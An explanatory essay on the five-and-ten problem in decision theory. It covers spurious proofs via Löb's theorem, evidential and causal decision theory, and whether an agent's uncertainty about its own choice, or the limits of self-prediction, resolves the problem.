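# Uncertainty about one's own choice as an answer to the five-and-ten problem

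## Why knowing your own choice makes other choices hard to evaluate

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should obviously take the $10. Yet researchers have written down simple agents that have full information about this choice, make no logical mistakes, and take the $5. These agents go wrong because they reason about themselves as well as the money. Once an agent has worked out what it will do, it has no obvious way to work out what would happen if it did something else.

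The problem came out of discussions in the early 2010s on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. A common reply is that real agents have limited computing power, so they stay unsure of their choice until they make it and never meet the difficulty. More than one thing goes wrong in the problem, and whether the reply works depends on exactly what those things are.

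### An agent inside the world it reasons about

Most decision theory places the agent outside the problem it is solving. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this arrangement to a person playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. A player who understands it well enough can work out what each possible input produces and pick the best one. Nothing in the game depends on how the player thinks, so the player never has to reason about their own thinking.

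An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its choice is a fact about that world. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program with a copy of its own source code. Then its choice follows from things it already knows, just as the thousandth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, an idealisation called logical omniscience. Under that idealisation, an agent that knows its own code also knows which action it will take before it acts, and it is then unclear what it means to call the other actions worse.

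The puzzle is hard to see from the outside, where anyone can say that an agent that takes the $10 does better than one that takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this comparison swaps one agent for another and keeps the rest of the world fixed. Whoever makes the comparison has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. The agent doesn't start with that separation, only with a world that includes the agent.

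### Dividing by zero

The most familiar way to evaluate an action is to suppose that one takes it and ask what to expect. In probability theory the ratio formula expresses this supposition:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The left side is the probability of B given A. When A is "the agent takes this action", P(A) is the agent's act credence, the probability it assigns to taking the action. The conditional expectation of the action is the average utility the agent expects given that it takes the action, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its conditional probability.

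Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.2 to taking the $5 and 0.8 to taking the $10, and is certain that each bill pays its face value. The probability that it takes the $10 and receives $10 is then 0.8. Dividing this by the 0.8 credence in taking the $10 gives a conditional probability of 1, so the conditional expectation of taking the $10 is $10. For the $5, 0.2 divided by 0.2 is also 1, so the conditional expectation is $5. The act credences cancel, and they would still cancel if the agent thought it had one chance in a million of taking the $10.

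If P(A) is 0, then P(A and B) is also 0, because A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. The formula P(A and B)/P(A) then becomes 0/0, so the expected value of doing A is undefined, not $0. An agent certain that it will take the $5 can calculate an expected value of $5 for doing so, but it has no expected value for taking the $10 to compare it with.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the general problem. In a deterministic environment, an accurate enough description assigns probability zero to every action the agent will not take. Probabilities conditional on those actions are therefore undefined, so the agent cannot use them to evaluate the alternatives and know that its choice is best.

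### If-then statements about things that do not happen

An agent could use proofs instead of probabilities. For each action, it could try to prove a statement such as "if I take the $10, I get $10", then take the action with the best provable result. Division by zero leaves an action the agent is certain not to take without a value, but with proofs such an action can have too many. If the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it can prove that taking the $10 leads to any result at all, because an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true.

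In formal logic, an if-then statement (a material conditional) is false only when its first part, the antecedent, is true and its second part, the consequent, is false. So whenever the antecedent is false, the whole statement is true, whatever the consequent is. For an agent that takes the $5 instead of the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" is true, but so are "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $1 million."

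Requiring if-then statements about actions to be provable, and not just true, does not help. If a system can prove that an agent will not take an action, it can also prove every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then X". Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always outputs Low, where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. A procedure that searches for the best provable outcome may recommend Med to this program, because the program provably never outputs Med, which makes "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" a theorem.

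### A program that takes the $5

Demski and Garrabrant show the failure with an agent a few lines long. Here A is the agent, U is the world, and each program has access to the source code of both.

```
A():
    until time runs out, look for a proof of some sentence
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    proof found in which x > y?  return 5
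    no such proof?               return 10

U():
    A() = 10?  return 10
    A() = 5?   return 5
```

The agent receives whichever bill it picks. It first looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10 by default. It seems safe to expect that it will find no such proof, because taking the $5 does not pay more.

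It does find one, given enough time, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem is this:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The condition □P → P means that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this condition only for sentences P that it also proves, though one might expect it to prove the condition for every sentence.

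The argument for the theorem relies on three properties of provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter on mathematical logic, traces to a 1939 textbook by Hilbert and Bernays and to Löb's later streamlining. First, if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, it proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B. Third, it proves that if A is provable, so is "A is provable". A standard self-reference technique gives a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, then so are "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable", and therefore so is P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. With the assumption □P → P, it also proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So the system proves L, hence □L, and hence P.

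Löb's theorem comes up often in this research because, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains in announcing Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, it illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The five-and-ten agent does this. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
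2. Then the agent's search turns up a proof in which x is 5 and y is 0. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The world returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent returns only one value, so "A() = 10" is false. The second half of P has a false antecedent and is therefore true.
5. So P is true.

Every step follows from the code of the two programs, which is also available to the proof system, so the system can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

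Löb's theorem in its usual form covers proofs of any length, but the agent stops searching after a while. A version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length covers this case, provided that the bound is large enough. Oddly, an agent that searches only briefly finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, while one that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant stress that further thought or learning will not remove this error.

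The proof is called spurious, although it contains no false step. No line of U returns 0, so the claim that the $10 pays nothing is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and that claim is why the agent never takes it. Outside the setting of proofs, the general term is "spurious counterfactual", which means a false or baseless belief that persists because the agent never takes the action the belief is about. If the agent took the $10 once, it would get $10 and no longer hold the belief.

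### Why the $5 wins and not the $10

Let Q be P with 5 and 10 swapped: "if A() = 10 then U() = 10, and if A() = 5 then U() = 0". Why doesn't the same argument from Löb's theorem prove Q, and so lead the agent to take the $10?

Several readers asked this question in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the same material on LessWrong. Demski answered that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code. The program first checks for a proof that favours the $5, and if the check were written the other way round, the same reasoning would lead it to the $10. The commenter Eigil Rischel explained why the mirror-image argument fails. The program returns 5 if it finds a proof favouring the $5, and returns 10 only if it fails to find one. A proof of Q therefore does not by itself make the agent return 10, because there might also be a proof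 favouring the $5, and the proof system cannot rule that out without proving its own consistency. So the system never proves □Q → Q, the premise that Löb's theorem needs.

Demski's answer also covers a fairer program that replaces the lopsided code and acts on whichever comparison it proves first. A proof search has to go through the proofs in some order, and that order determines which bill the agent takes, so a designer could favour the $5 without noticing. People who build theorem provers do not usually think about this because they picture the proofs as a fixed stock to search through. Here, the order in which the agent finds proofs can make one theorem true and another false.

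Searching for short proofs first works in the simple case, because the genuine proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, considered a world in which the branch that pays $10 first runs a long, complicated calculation. The genuine proof has to work through this calculation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof doesn't need to cover that branch and stays about the same length. An agent that prefers short proofs may well find the spurious one first. Slepnev also noted that if the complicated branch pays $0 instead of $10, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

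One commenter, Ian Televan, objected that none of this shows an agent failing to maximise anything, because the program does not compute the best action. It returns 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and it finds one. Demski conceded that the program makes no error in computing a maximum, but held that it is still a bad design because it takes $5 when $10 is on offer, and its code looks sensible to anyone who has not heard of spurious proofs. According to Demski, someone had once seriously proposed something like it. The example seems best read as a warning about a kind of design. How far the warning applies to designs that do not search for proofs is a separate question.

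### Missing values and wrong values

The division by zero and the spurious proof both come from an agent's knowledge of its own choice, but they are different failures, which discussions of the five-and-ten problem often conflate. An agent's counterfactual expectation of an action is the utility it expects if it were to take that action, however it arrives at the figure. The division by zero leaves the counterfactual expectation of taking the $10 undefined, while the spurious proof gives it a definite but wrong value of $0.

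Fixing undefined conditional expectations does not necessarily fix wrong ones. Any credence above zero in an act, however small, avoids the undefined ratio 0/0. But suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 in taking the $10, made up of 0.009 for taking it and getting nothing and 0.001 for taking it and getting $10. The ratio formula then gives a conditional expectation of $1, so the agent takes the $5. As long as it keeps doing so, it sees nothing that would correct the estimate. Soares and Fallenstein also note that conditional probabilities are sometimes undefined and may also reflect whatever could in fact cause the agent to take the action, which need not bear on what the action would achieve.

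Grading an agent's beliefs by whether they turn out true doesn't help either. A comment under Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) gives an example. A world gives 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's source of probabilities assigns 99% to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its antecedent is false, so a scoring rule that penalises confidence in falsehoods applies no penalty, even though the agent got 995 less than it would have from action 1.

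People seem to manage all this without effort, and another reader of the 2018 post asked what in human decision-making could be so hard to formalise. Demski replied that people who think about themselves do form strange beliefs about what they will not do. Someone sure of taking the $10 might imagine that they could take the $5 only if they had gone blind. This belief is absurd but harmless, since it still makes the $5 look bad. A formal agent sure of taking the $5 can hold a similarly absurd belief about the $10, and take the $5 because of it. On this view, part of what a theory of choice has to explain is why people hardly ever make that mistake.

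### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two main theories of rational choice differ over how to evaluate an action. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest conditional expectation. Calculating that expectation requires the ratio formula, which gives 0/0 for any action the agent is certain not to take.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose effects it expects to be best. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent represents its world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links leading into the point that stands for its own action, sets that point to the action it is evaluating, and works out the effects. The agent never divides by its credence that it will take the action, so it can evaluate even an action of probability zero. But the method needs a graph in which a single point stands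 for the agent's action, and an accurate description of an embedded agent contains transistors or neurons but no such point. Someone has to draw a boundary around the agent first, and this is the same boundary between agent and world that made the five-and-ten problem look easy from the outside.

The standard test case for the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. EDT recommends taking only the second box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and the first box adds $1,000 either way. Agents who take only the second box usually leave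 with $1,000,000, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

### How the problem came about

The five-and-ten problem began as a flaw in an attempt to do without either theory. Slepnev's 2010 post described a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where the agent has the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I return this action, the world returns that utility". It then returns the action with the highest utility it found. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so it takes one box.

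Most of the statements the agent proves have false antecedents, since it takes only one action. Slepnev gave a reason why this need not matter. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the supposition that it takes some other action, it could also derive that this action pays an enormous sum. It would then take the action, so the supposition would be true and arithmetic would be inconsistent. This argument rules out proofs that overrate an untaken action, because an agent that overrates an action takes it and so tests the estimate. It does not rule out proofs that underrate one, as in a spurious counterfactual, because the agent then avoids the action and never tests the estimate.

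Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs endanger agents of this kind, and Slepnev's 2012 post gave a concrete example. In it, a separate program gives the agent proofs, and the agent acts on any valid proof that some action is best. By Löb's theorem, the program can find a valid proof that the action worth 5 is best even when another is worth 10. Slepnev called the program malicious, but a designer might build one like it by accident, which was the point about complicated branches and short proofs.

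After a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein asked in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* which agents are vulnerable to the problem. An agent that acts as soon as it can prove that an action reaches some fixed goal, say a utility of at least 7, is safe, because it needs a proof only about the action it takes. A maximiser is not safe, because it must also assign a utility to the actions it rejects. Fallenstein noted that realistic agents can rarely prove that any action is optimal, but dropping the need for such a proof does not remove the problem. An agent that keeps to a fallback option unless it can prove that something else is better still compares two utilities, and it can go wrong in the same way if its fallback is the $10. The program in *Embedded Agency* is an agent of this kind.

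These early agents all worked with proofs, so they could prove a statement or fail to, but could not be 70% sure of it. The probabilistic form of the problem, with its division by zero, raises the question of what probabilities an agent could assign to its own choice when that choice follows from code it has already read. A logically omniscient agent can assign only 0 or 1. The alternative is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet computed. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, a logically uncertain reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's full source code without knowing what the program outputs. If that program is the reasoner itself, it can assign a credence above zero to taking the $5 and to taking the $10, and the ratio formula then gives a value for each. The reply that appeals to limited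 computing power starts from this kind of uncertainty.

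## The argument that bounded agents avoid the problem

According to the bounded-reasoner reply, the five-and-ten problem arises from assuming logical omniscience, which no real agent has. A real agent has to work out its choice, and while it does so, it can compare the two bills using only ordinary conditional expectations.

People who make this argument tend to do so in a sentence or two, which hides how many steps it has:

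1. While a bounded agent compares its options, it has not finished computing which one it will choose.
2. So its act credence for each option lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. So the conditional expectation of every option is defined.
4. Conditional expectations that are defined are good enough to choose by.
5. So the agent needs no theory of logically impossible suppositions.

The conclusion matters because such a theory would be hard to build. Suppose an agent's code in fact returns 5. Then "this code returns 10" is false in the same way as "7 is an even number", and anyone who reasons from it for long enough reaches a contradiction. An agent that knows its code has to suppose something of this kind when it asks what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals and note that the need for them rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual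 reasoning. If the bounded-reasoner reply is right, nobody needs a new account, at least for making choices.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent is partway through deciding. It has a credence of 0.6 that it will take the $10 and get $10, and a credence of 0.4 that it will take the $5 and get $5. These add up to 1, so it gives no credence to anything else, such as taking the $10 and getting nothing. The conditional expectations are:

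Taking the $10: (0.6 × $10) / 0.6 = $10

Taking the $5: (0.4 × $5) / 0.4 = $5

An EDT agent therefore takes the $10.

The agent needs to be uncertain about its choice only until it has compared the options. Before the comparison, it expects to win 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $5 = $8. Afterward it takes the $10, and its credence in doing so can rise to 1. The expected payoff conditional on taking the $5 is then undefined, but the agent no longer needs that value.

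Because the act credences cancel, an agent that instead assigned 0.6 to taking the $5 and 0.4 to taking the $10 would still have taken the $10, contrary to its own forecast. The spurious proof is different because its conclusion becomes true as a result of the agent finding the proof.

The example takes premise 4 for granted, since the agent has no false beliefs about what the $10 pays.

In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a framework in which an agent assigns probabilities to its own acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) contrasts it with the framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's framework, the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to its own acts, so it cannot be 60% sure that it will take the $10. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, "I take the $10" is a proposition like "it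 rains", and every proposition that the agent considers possible has a probability above zero, so division by zero cannot happen.

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework achieves this by leaving out anything the agent regards as impossible. Herrmann and colleagues count that as a merit, since it seems unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they are sure cannot occur. In the five-and-ten problem, though, it means that an agent certain of taking the $5 cannot rank the proposition "I take the $10". The framework suits an agent that satisfies premise 2, but it gives no reason to think any agent does. Its three advocates don't claim it solves every problem of embedded agency, and Herrmann thinks it needs an addition to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over something.

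### Who has made the argument

The fullest statement comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, who in 2020 described a position called counterfactual nonrealism. It holds that there is no fact of the matter about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets. Taylor asks the reader to imagine being a robot that takes action X and later runs a copy of its own source code, which outputs X. While deciding, the robot believed that it could do either X or Y. A nonrealist can accept that belief as an expression of the robot's uncertainty at the time, without needing a possible world in which the same code returns Y, because the choice was open only to a reasoner that had not yet done the computation.

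This covers premise 1 and much of premise 5, but the middle of the argument differs. Taylor's nonrealist uses material conditionals rather than conditional expectations. It asks what must follow if it takes X, and it picks the action with the best guaranteed result. Taylor noted that an agent may become sure of its action before taking it, which brings back spurious counterfactuals. She also noted that nonrealism makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice, because an observer with more computing power may see only one possible action where the chooser saw several. By the time she wrote this, she had come to prefer another view, on which an agent that acted differently would have had different source code.

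Demski suggested in the discussion that conditional beliefs would fit nonrealism better than material conditionals. In the simplest version, the agent conditions on each action. This change makes counterfactual nonrealism almost the same as the bounded-reasoner reply. Demski did not endorse the result, thinking that conditional probability as usually defined still behaves too much like material implication in some problems.

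The LessWrong post *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* presents an agent's uncertainty about itself as protection. It defines an agent as autonomous with respect to a predictor if the predictor cannot work out what the agent will do, and holds that people are autonomous with respect to themselves. An agent that is not autonomous with respect to itself could believe that it will always take the $5 and then always take it. This belief is a fixed point, a self-prediction that comes true when the agent holds it. But "I will always take the $10" is also a fixed point, and consistency alone does not favour the better one. An agent that does not know its choice until it has finished deciding is not committed to either one while it deliberates.

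The post's solution also relies on functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Such an agent considers each fixed point separately and picks the one with the highest expected utility. The solution seems to depend mostly on this comparison. Uncertainty keeps both fixed points available, but the agent still needs some way to evaluate them, contrary to premise 5. The post describes the whole argument as mere intuition, offered in the hope of prompting further research.

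A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum stated premise 1 more crisply in a discussion of epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes a random action on a small fraction of occasions so that no action ever has probability zero. The commenter called this a hack and said that a correct decision theory should need only the "natural amount of uncertainty" that an agent has because it is still thinking and might yet find a good argument for any of its options. Another reader objected that exploration is standard in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts. The reply was that exploration in those problems gathers information for later rounds, which a single choice does not have.

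The commenter did not claim to have such a theory, but wanted to see the idea formalised. One respondent agreed that exploration was a hack, but argued that where an agent's open-mindedness comes from is a separate question from how it should evaluate counterfactuals. If so, an argument for premise 2 does not support premise 4, even when the uncertainty arises naturally.

Abe Dillon objected more broadly, in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, that the five-and-ten problem is one more example of how brittle logic-based systems are. Dillon said that people had all but abandoned these systems for stochastic ones when dealing with the real world. On this view, anyone who speaks of an agent "knowing" its own actions, or of "correct" counterfactuals, assumes definitive results that a real agent never has.

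Dillon ended the comment by asking why an embedded agent could not search through the possible outcomes of its actions in advance, as any other agent does, rather than by defending conditional expectations. Dillon thought this was possible because the actions open to an agent are, at some level, finite and clearly defined. But such a search needs a list of actions and a way to work out where each one leads, so it assumes a separation between agent and world that an embedded agent lacks. The one user who replied disputed whether such a clear boundary exists and did not address the point about self-knowledge.

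Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, may have held a related hope. Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, quotes Nate Soares on why Dai did not endorse the approach that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky took in their paper on functional decision theory. Soares recalled that Dai was holding out for an account of logically impossible suppositions that would come from conditioning on a logically uncertain probability distribution. Soares said he was speaking from memory and did not want to put words in Dai's mouth. If Soares remembered correctly, Dai's hope is more modest than premise 5, because an agent would still reason about logically impossible suppositions but would do so using conditional probability.

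### Cannot know, do not know, need not consult

These versions of the reply rest on different claims about self-knowledge. The strongest claim would be that no agent *can* know its choice before making it. This would establish premise 2 for every agent in the five-and-ten problem, however powerful, because an agent that is not certain which bill it will take must give some credence to taking each.

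With a third option, an agent can be uncertain about its choice and still face the problem. Suppose there is also a $20 bill, and the agent is unsure whether it will take the $5 or the $10 but is certain that it won't take the $20. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $20 is then 0/0, which is undefined. Premise 2 fails here because it requires that the agent has not ruled out any of its options.

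None of the people above shows that an agent can't know its choice in advance. Taylor explicitly allows that an agent may become sure of its action, and uncertainty can protect an agent only if the agent could otherwise be certain. An agent can also learn its choice without computing it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor could tell the agent its prediction, or related information. If the agent would fulfil a particular prediction after hearing it, the predictor can steer the agent by announcing that prediction.

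Dillon makes a more cautious claim, that agents *do not* in practice know their choices in advance. The commenter's remark about unfinished thinking also fits it. This claim supports premise 2 only for the agents it is true of. Because it describes existing agents, more computing power or a better self-model could make it false.

Even if bounded agents do avoid the problem, this argument may miss the reason for studying it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that know their own actions because the case exposes a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, not because they worry that future machines will get into trouble by inferring their own actions. The confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money. They say that logical omniscience makes the problem unavoidable, but that giving it up does not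 solve the problem. If existing agents choose well because they are uncertain of their choices, someone still has to explain how that uncertainty leads to sensible estimates for the options they reject.

The remaining claim is that an agent *need not consult* its self-knowledge while it is choosing. It may know that it will take the $10 but set this aside when it compares the bills. Ian Televan, in the comments on *Decision Theory*, described ordinary human deliberation in this way. When Televan imagines choosing the worse of two actions, the scenario seems coherent only because he ignores some of its details, which he calls selective blindness. On closer thought, the scenario is impossible, because someone determined to take the best action would never have chosen the worse one. Demski thought that many people would recognise this description, and that the problem was to formalise the kind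 of selective blindness that reliably gives good results.

This version establishes premise 3 without premises 1 and 2. The agent can finish predicting its own choice and be certain of the result, as long as it calculates its conditional expectations from beliefs that exclude that result. But this weakens premise 5, because somebody has to specify which beliefs to exclude, and a rule for doing so is already a theory of how to suppose that one acts differently.

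Leaving out all self-knowledge would be a mistake. Another commenter on the post, David Manheim, imagined someone at 10 p.m. with a five-page report due at 10 a.m. This person knows they will reason worse at 1 a.m., so they should choose a bedtime now instead of later. They should also use what they know about how they work after too little sleep. They need many predictions about their own future behaviour, and have to ignore only the prediction of the choice they are currently making. If an agent can derive that prediction from its other beliefs, it is not obvious how to remove it and keep the rest.

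### The premises in dispute

Premise 1 comes close to describing what deciding is, and premise 3 follows from premise 2 by arithmetic. If premises 3 and 4 are true, conditional expectations are enough, and premise 5 follows. The dispute is therefore over premises 2 and 4.

Soares and Fallenstein mention something like this reply in passing. They accept that inducing uncertainty about how the agent will act partly fixes the problem of undefined conditional probabilities, but they call this unsatisfactory. They think the main fault is in what a conditional probability measures, so they would reject premise 4 even if premise 2 were secure. Demski and Garrabrant consider a different source of uncertainty, that an AI may know its source code perfectly but can never know its hardware perfectly. They object similarly that uncertainty makes counterfactual expectations well defined but doesn't make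 them reasonable.

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant put forward a view that seems almost the reverse of the bounded-reasoner reply. On this view, which Garrabrant only partially held, a refined form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, and trouble starts when a reasoner that is not ideal pretends to be one. According to the reply, an agent's limits make it safe to choose by conditional expectations, whereas on Garrabrant's view those limits can make doing so catastrophic. The two views are compatible up to a point, because limited computing power could keep an agent's act credences away from 0 and 1, as premise 2 requires, while also making its other beliefs too unreliable for premise 4.

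On premise 2, some kinds of uncertainty are easier to defend than others. When the commenter Gurkenglas suggested leaving a tiny probability on each bill, Garrabrant answered that this was exploration, because the agent would sometimes take the $10. Adding uncertainty without exploration would be worse, since nothing would justify it. An unfinished computation justifies uncertainty, which gives the bounded-reasoner reply an advantage over schemes that simply insert doubt.

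An agent can still go wrong before its computation finishes. The proof-searching program in *Embedded Agency* finds the spurious proof before making its choice. A supporter of the reply can fairly answer that this program compares provable if-then statements and has no credences, so the argument from premise 2 onwards does not apply to it. For an agent that does have credences, the supporter still has to show that none of them reaches 0 or 1 before the agent finishes comparing its options.

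## What stops an agent from predicting itself

Premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply holds only if an agent's credences in its own actions stay away from 0 and 1 until it has compared its options. Two general arguments about prediction each prove something weaker than this, though they can seem to guarantee it. The first is that an agent that simulates its own decision takes at least as long as it would take to decide. The second, the diagonal argument, is that nobody can correctly tell an agent what it will do if it always does the opposite of what it is told.

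### The cost of simulating oneself

Suppose an agent tries to learn its choice by running a full copy of its own decision process. The copy has to carry out every step that the agent would, so the agent saves no time. If the process itself begins with such a simulation, each copy has to start another, and none of them ever chooses between the $5 and the $10.

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2012) turned this idea into a theorem. Lloyd represents a decision-maker as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine takes a description of a question and answers yes or no. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical laws behind any decision. The machine has a time limit that depends on the length of its description and of the question, and if it has not answered by then, it counts as having answered no.

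Without the time limit, no method could predict every machine, because it would have to solve Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes. The limit makes prediction possible, but some predictions come late. We can show why by numbering the machines and using each number as a question too.

1. Suppose that some method predicts every machine's answer to every question within the time limit.
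2. Use the method to build a contrary machine. Given a number, it predicts how the machine with that number answers its own number, then gives the opposite answer.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary machine also meets the limit, and the method should predict it correctly.
4. Give the contrary machine its own number. It predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite one, so the prediction is wrong.

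So no such method can exist. The technique comes from Hartmanis and Stearns, who also showed in 1965 that a machine can do the contrary machine's job in roughly the square of the time limit, so the right answer can be computed, but not within the limit.

The theorem shows only that a prediction method that works for every machine must sometimes take longer than the machine it predicts. This does not support Lloyd's broader conclusion that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. The proof uses a machine built to defeat the method, and other machines can still be easy to predict, such as one that answers yes to everything. Lloyd grants that some deciders are always predictable and that better approximate methods can fail less and less often.

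The argument that self-prediction takes too much computation would be more useful if there were no shortcut for predicting most decisions. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that human behaviour may be "computationally irreducible", meaning that an observer can predict it only by simulating nearly every detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast this with the orbits of gas planets, which astronomers predict from Kepler's laws without tracking individual gas molecules. They conjecture that a universal computer, which can reproduce the output of any other machine, needs some form of step-by-step simulation to do so for most machines. They could not prove this, and they expect exceptions for machines with obvious inefficiencies. An agent that picks the larger of two bills seems likely to be an exception.

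The proof-searching program in *Embedded Agency* may check an enormous number of proofs before it acts, but a reader who knows Löb's theorem can work out in a few lines that it will take the $5, without running the search.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot fully predict its own future, even in a world without quantum randomness. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's work. Two concern the difficulty a machine has in storing a complete description of itself, including the act of describing. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness results to argue that a computer cannot work out in advance whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it then has. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could make the computer return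 an error message whenever it is given a mathematical question, which would make its response easy to predict.

In *Man as a Mechanism*, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay (1960) imagines a scientist who can observe someone's entire brain and calculate what it will do next. If the scientist shows this person a description of their breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how they breathe, but the scientist can allow for that in advance. The scientist can't do this for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description changes the state it describes. MacKay called a person's choice logically indeterminate for that person, even if a silent observer can predict it perfectly.

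After MacKay's talk, a listener asked about a scientist who calculates that a contrary man will choose prunes if told he will choose porridge, and so tells him he will choose porridge. MacKay answered that the scientist's private prediction of prunes would no longer be valid if he shared it with the man.

Some predictions still come true after the person hears them, though. Coghill (2023) reports in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* that MacKay accepted that a scientist might find a prediction that comes true if the person believes it. MacKay held that the person would be right to believe it but not wrong to disbelieve it, because their disbelief would make it false. Coghill thinks this misses the difference between what logic permits a person to believe and what that person can believe. He says that if a scientist told him he was about to have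 a full English breakfast without beans, he would believe it and then eat exactly that, since he would never have the beans.

A prediction of this kind is a fixed point, like the belief "I will always take the $5", and MacKay's argument rules out neither.

The diagonal argument is stronger for an agent that deliberately defies predictions. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious test subject called Bob. When Bob sees a forecast for an action, he does it if the stated probability is below 50% and refrains otherwise. Any forecast the machine shows him is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points. The 99% accuracy applies only when Bob has not seen the forecast.

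Askell also considers a case in which Bob is his own prediction machine. Here it may be reasonable to deny that he can rebel against the prediction. If Bob cannot help forming an accurate prediction between settling on an action and carrying it out, he never gets the chance to contradict it.

More computing power would not help the machine with Bob. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, raises this objection to Lloyd. Someone who could simulate their own decision quickly could still use the result to do something else. The obstacle is that the prediction reaches the agent before it acts, however fast the simulation runs. If Ismael is right, the diagonal argument has an advantage over the argument from slow simulation as a defence of premise 2, because faster hardware cannot defeat it.

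But it covers very few agents. Takács concludes from the paradox that no physical agent can predict itself, while Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that it makes even a deterministic universe unpredictable. For the five-and-ten problem, it is enough to look at how different agents respond when they hear a prediction:

| Agent | Hears "$5" | Hears "$10" | Correct predictions |
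|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | takes $10 | takes $5 | none |
| Compliant | takes $5 | takes $10 | "$5" and "$10" |
| Takes the $10 regardless | takes $10 | takes $10 | "$10" |

Rummens and Cuypers write the contrary agent's case as an equation. A correct prediction P has to equal the action A, but the agent makes A equal to not-P, so the predictor has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. For a compliant agent the equation is P = P, and any prediction solves it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem cares only about money and would lose $5 by defying a prediction that it will take the $10, so it has no reason to be contrary unless a designer deliberately makes it so.

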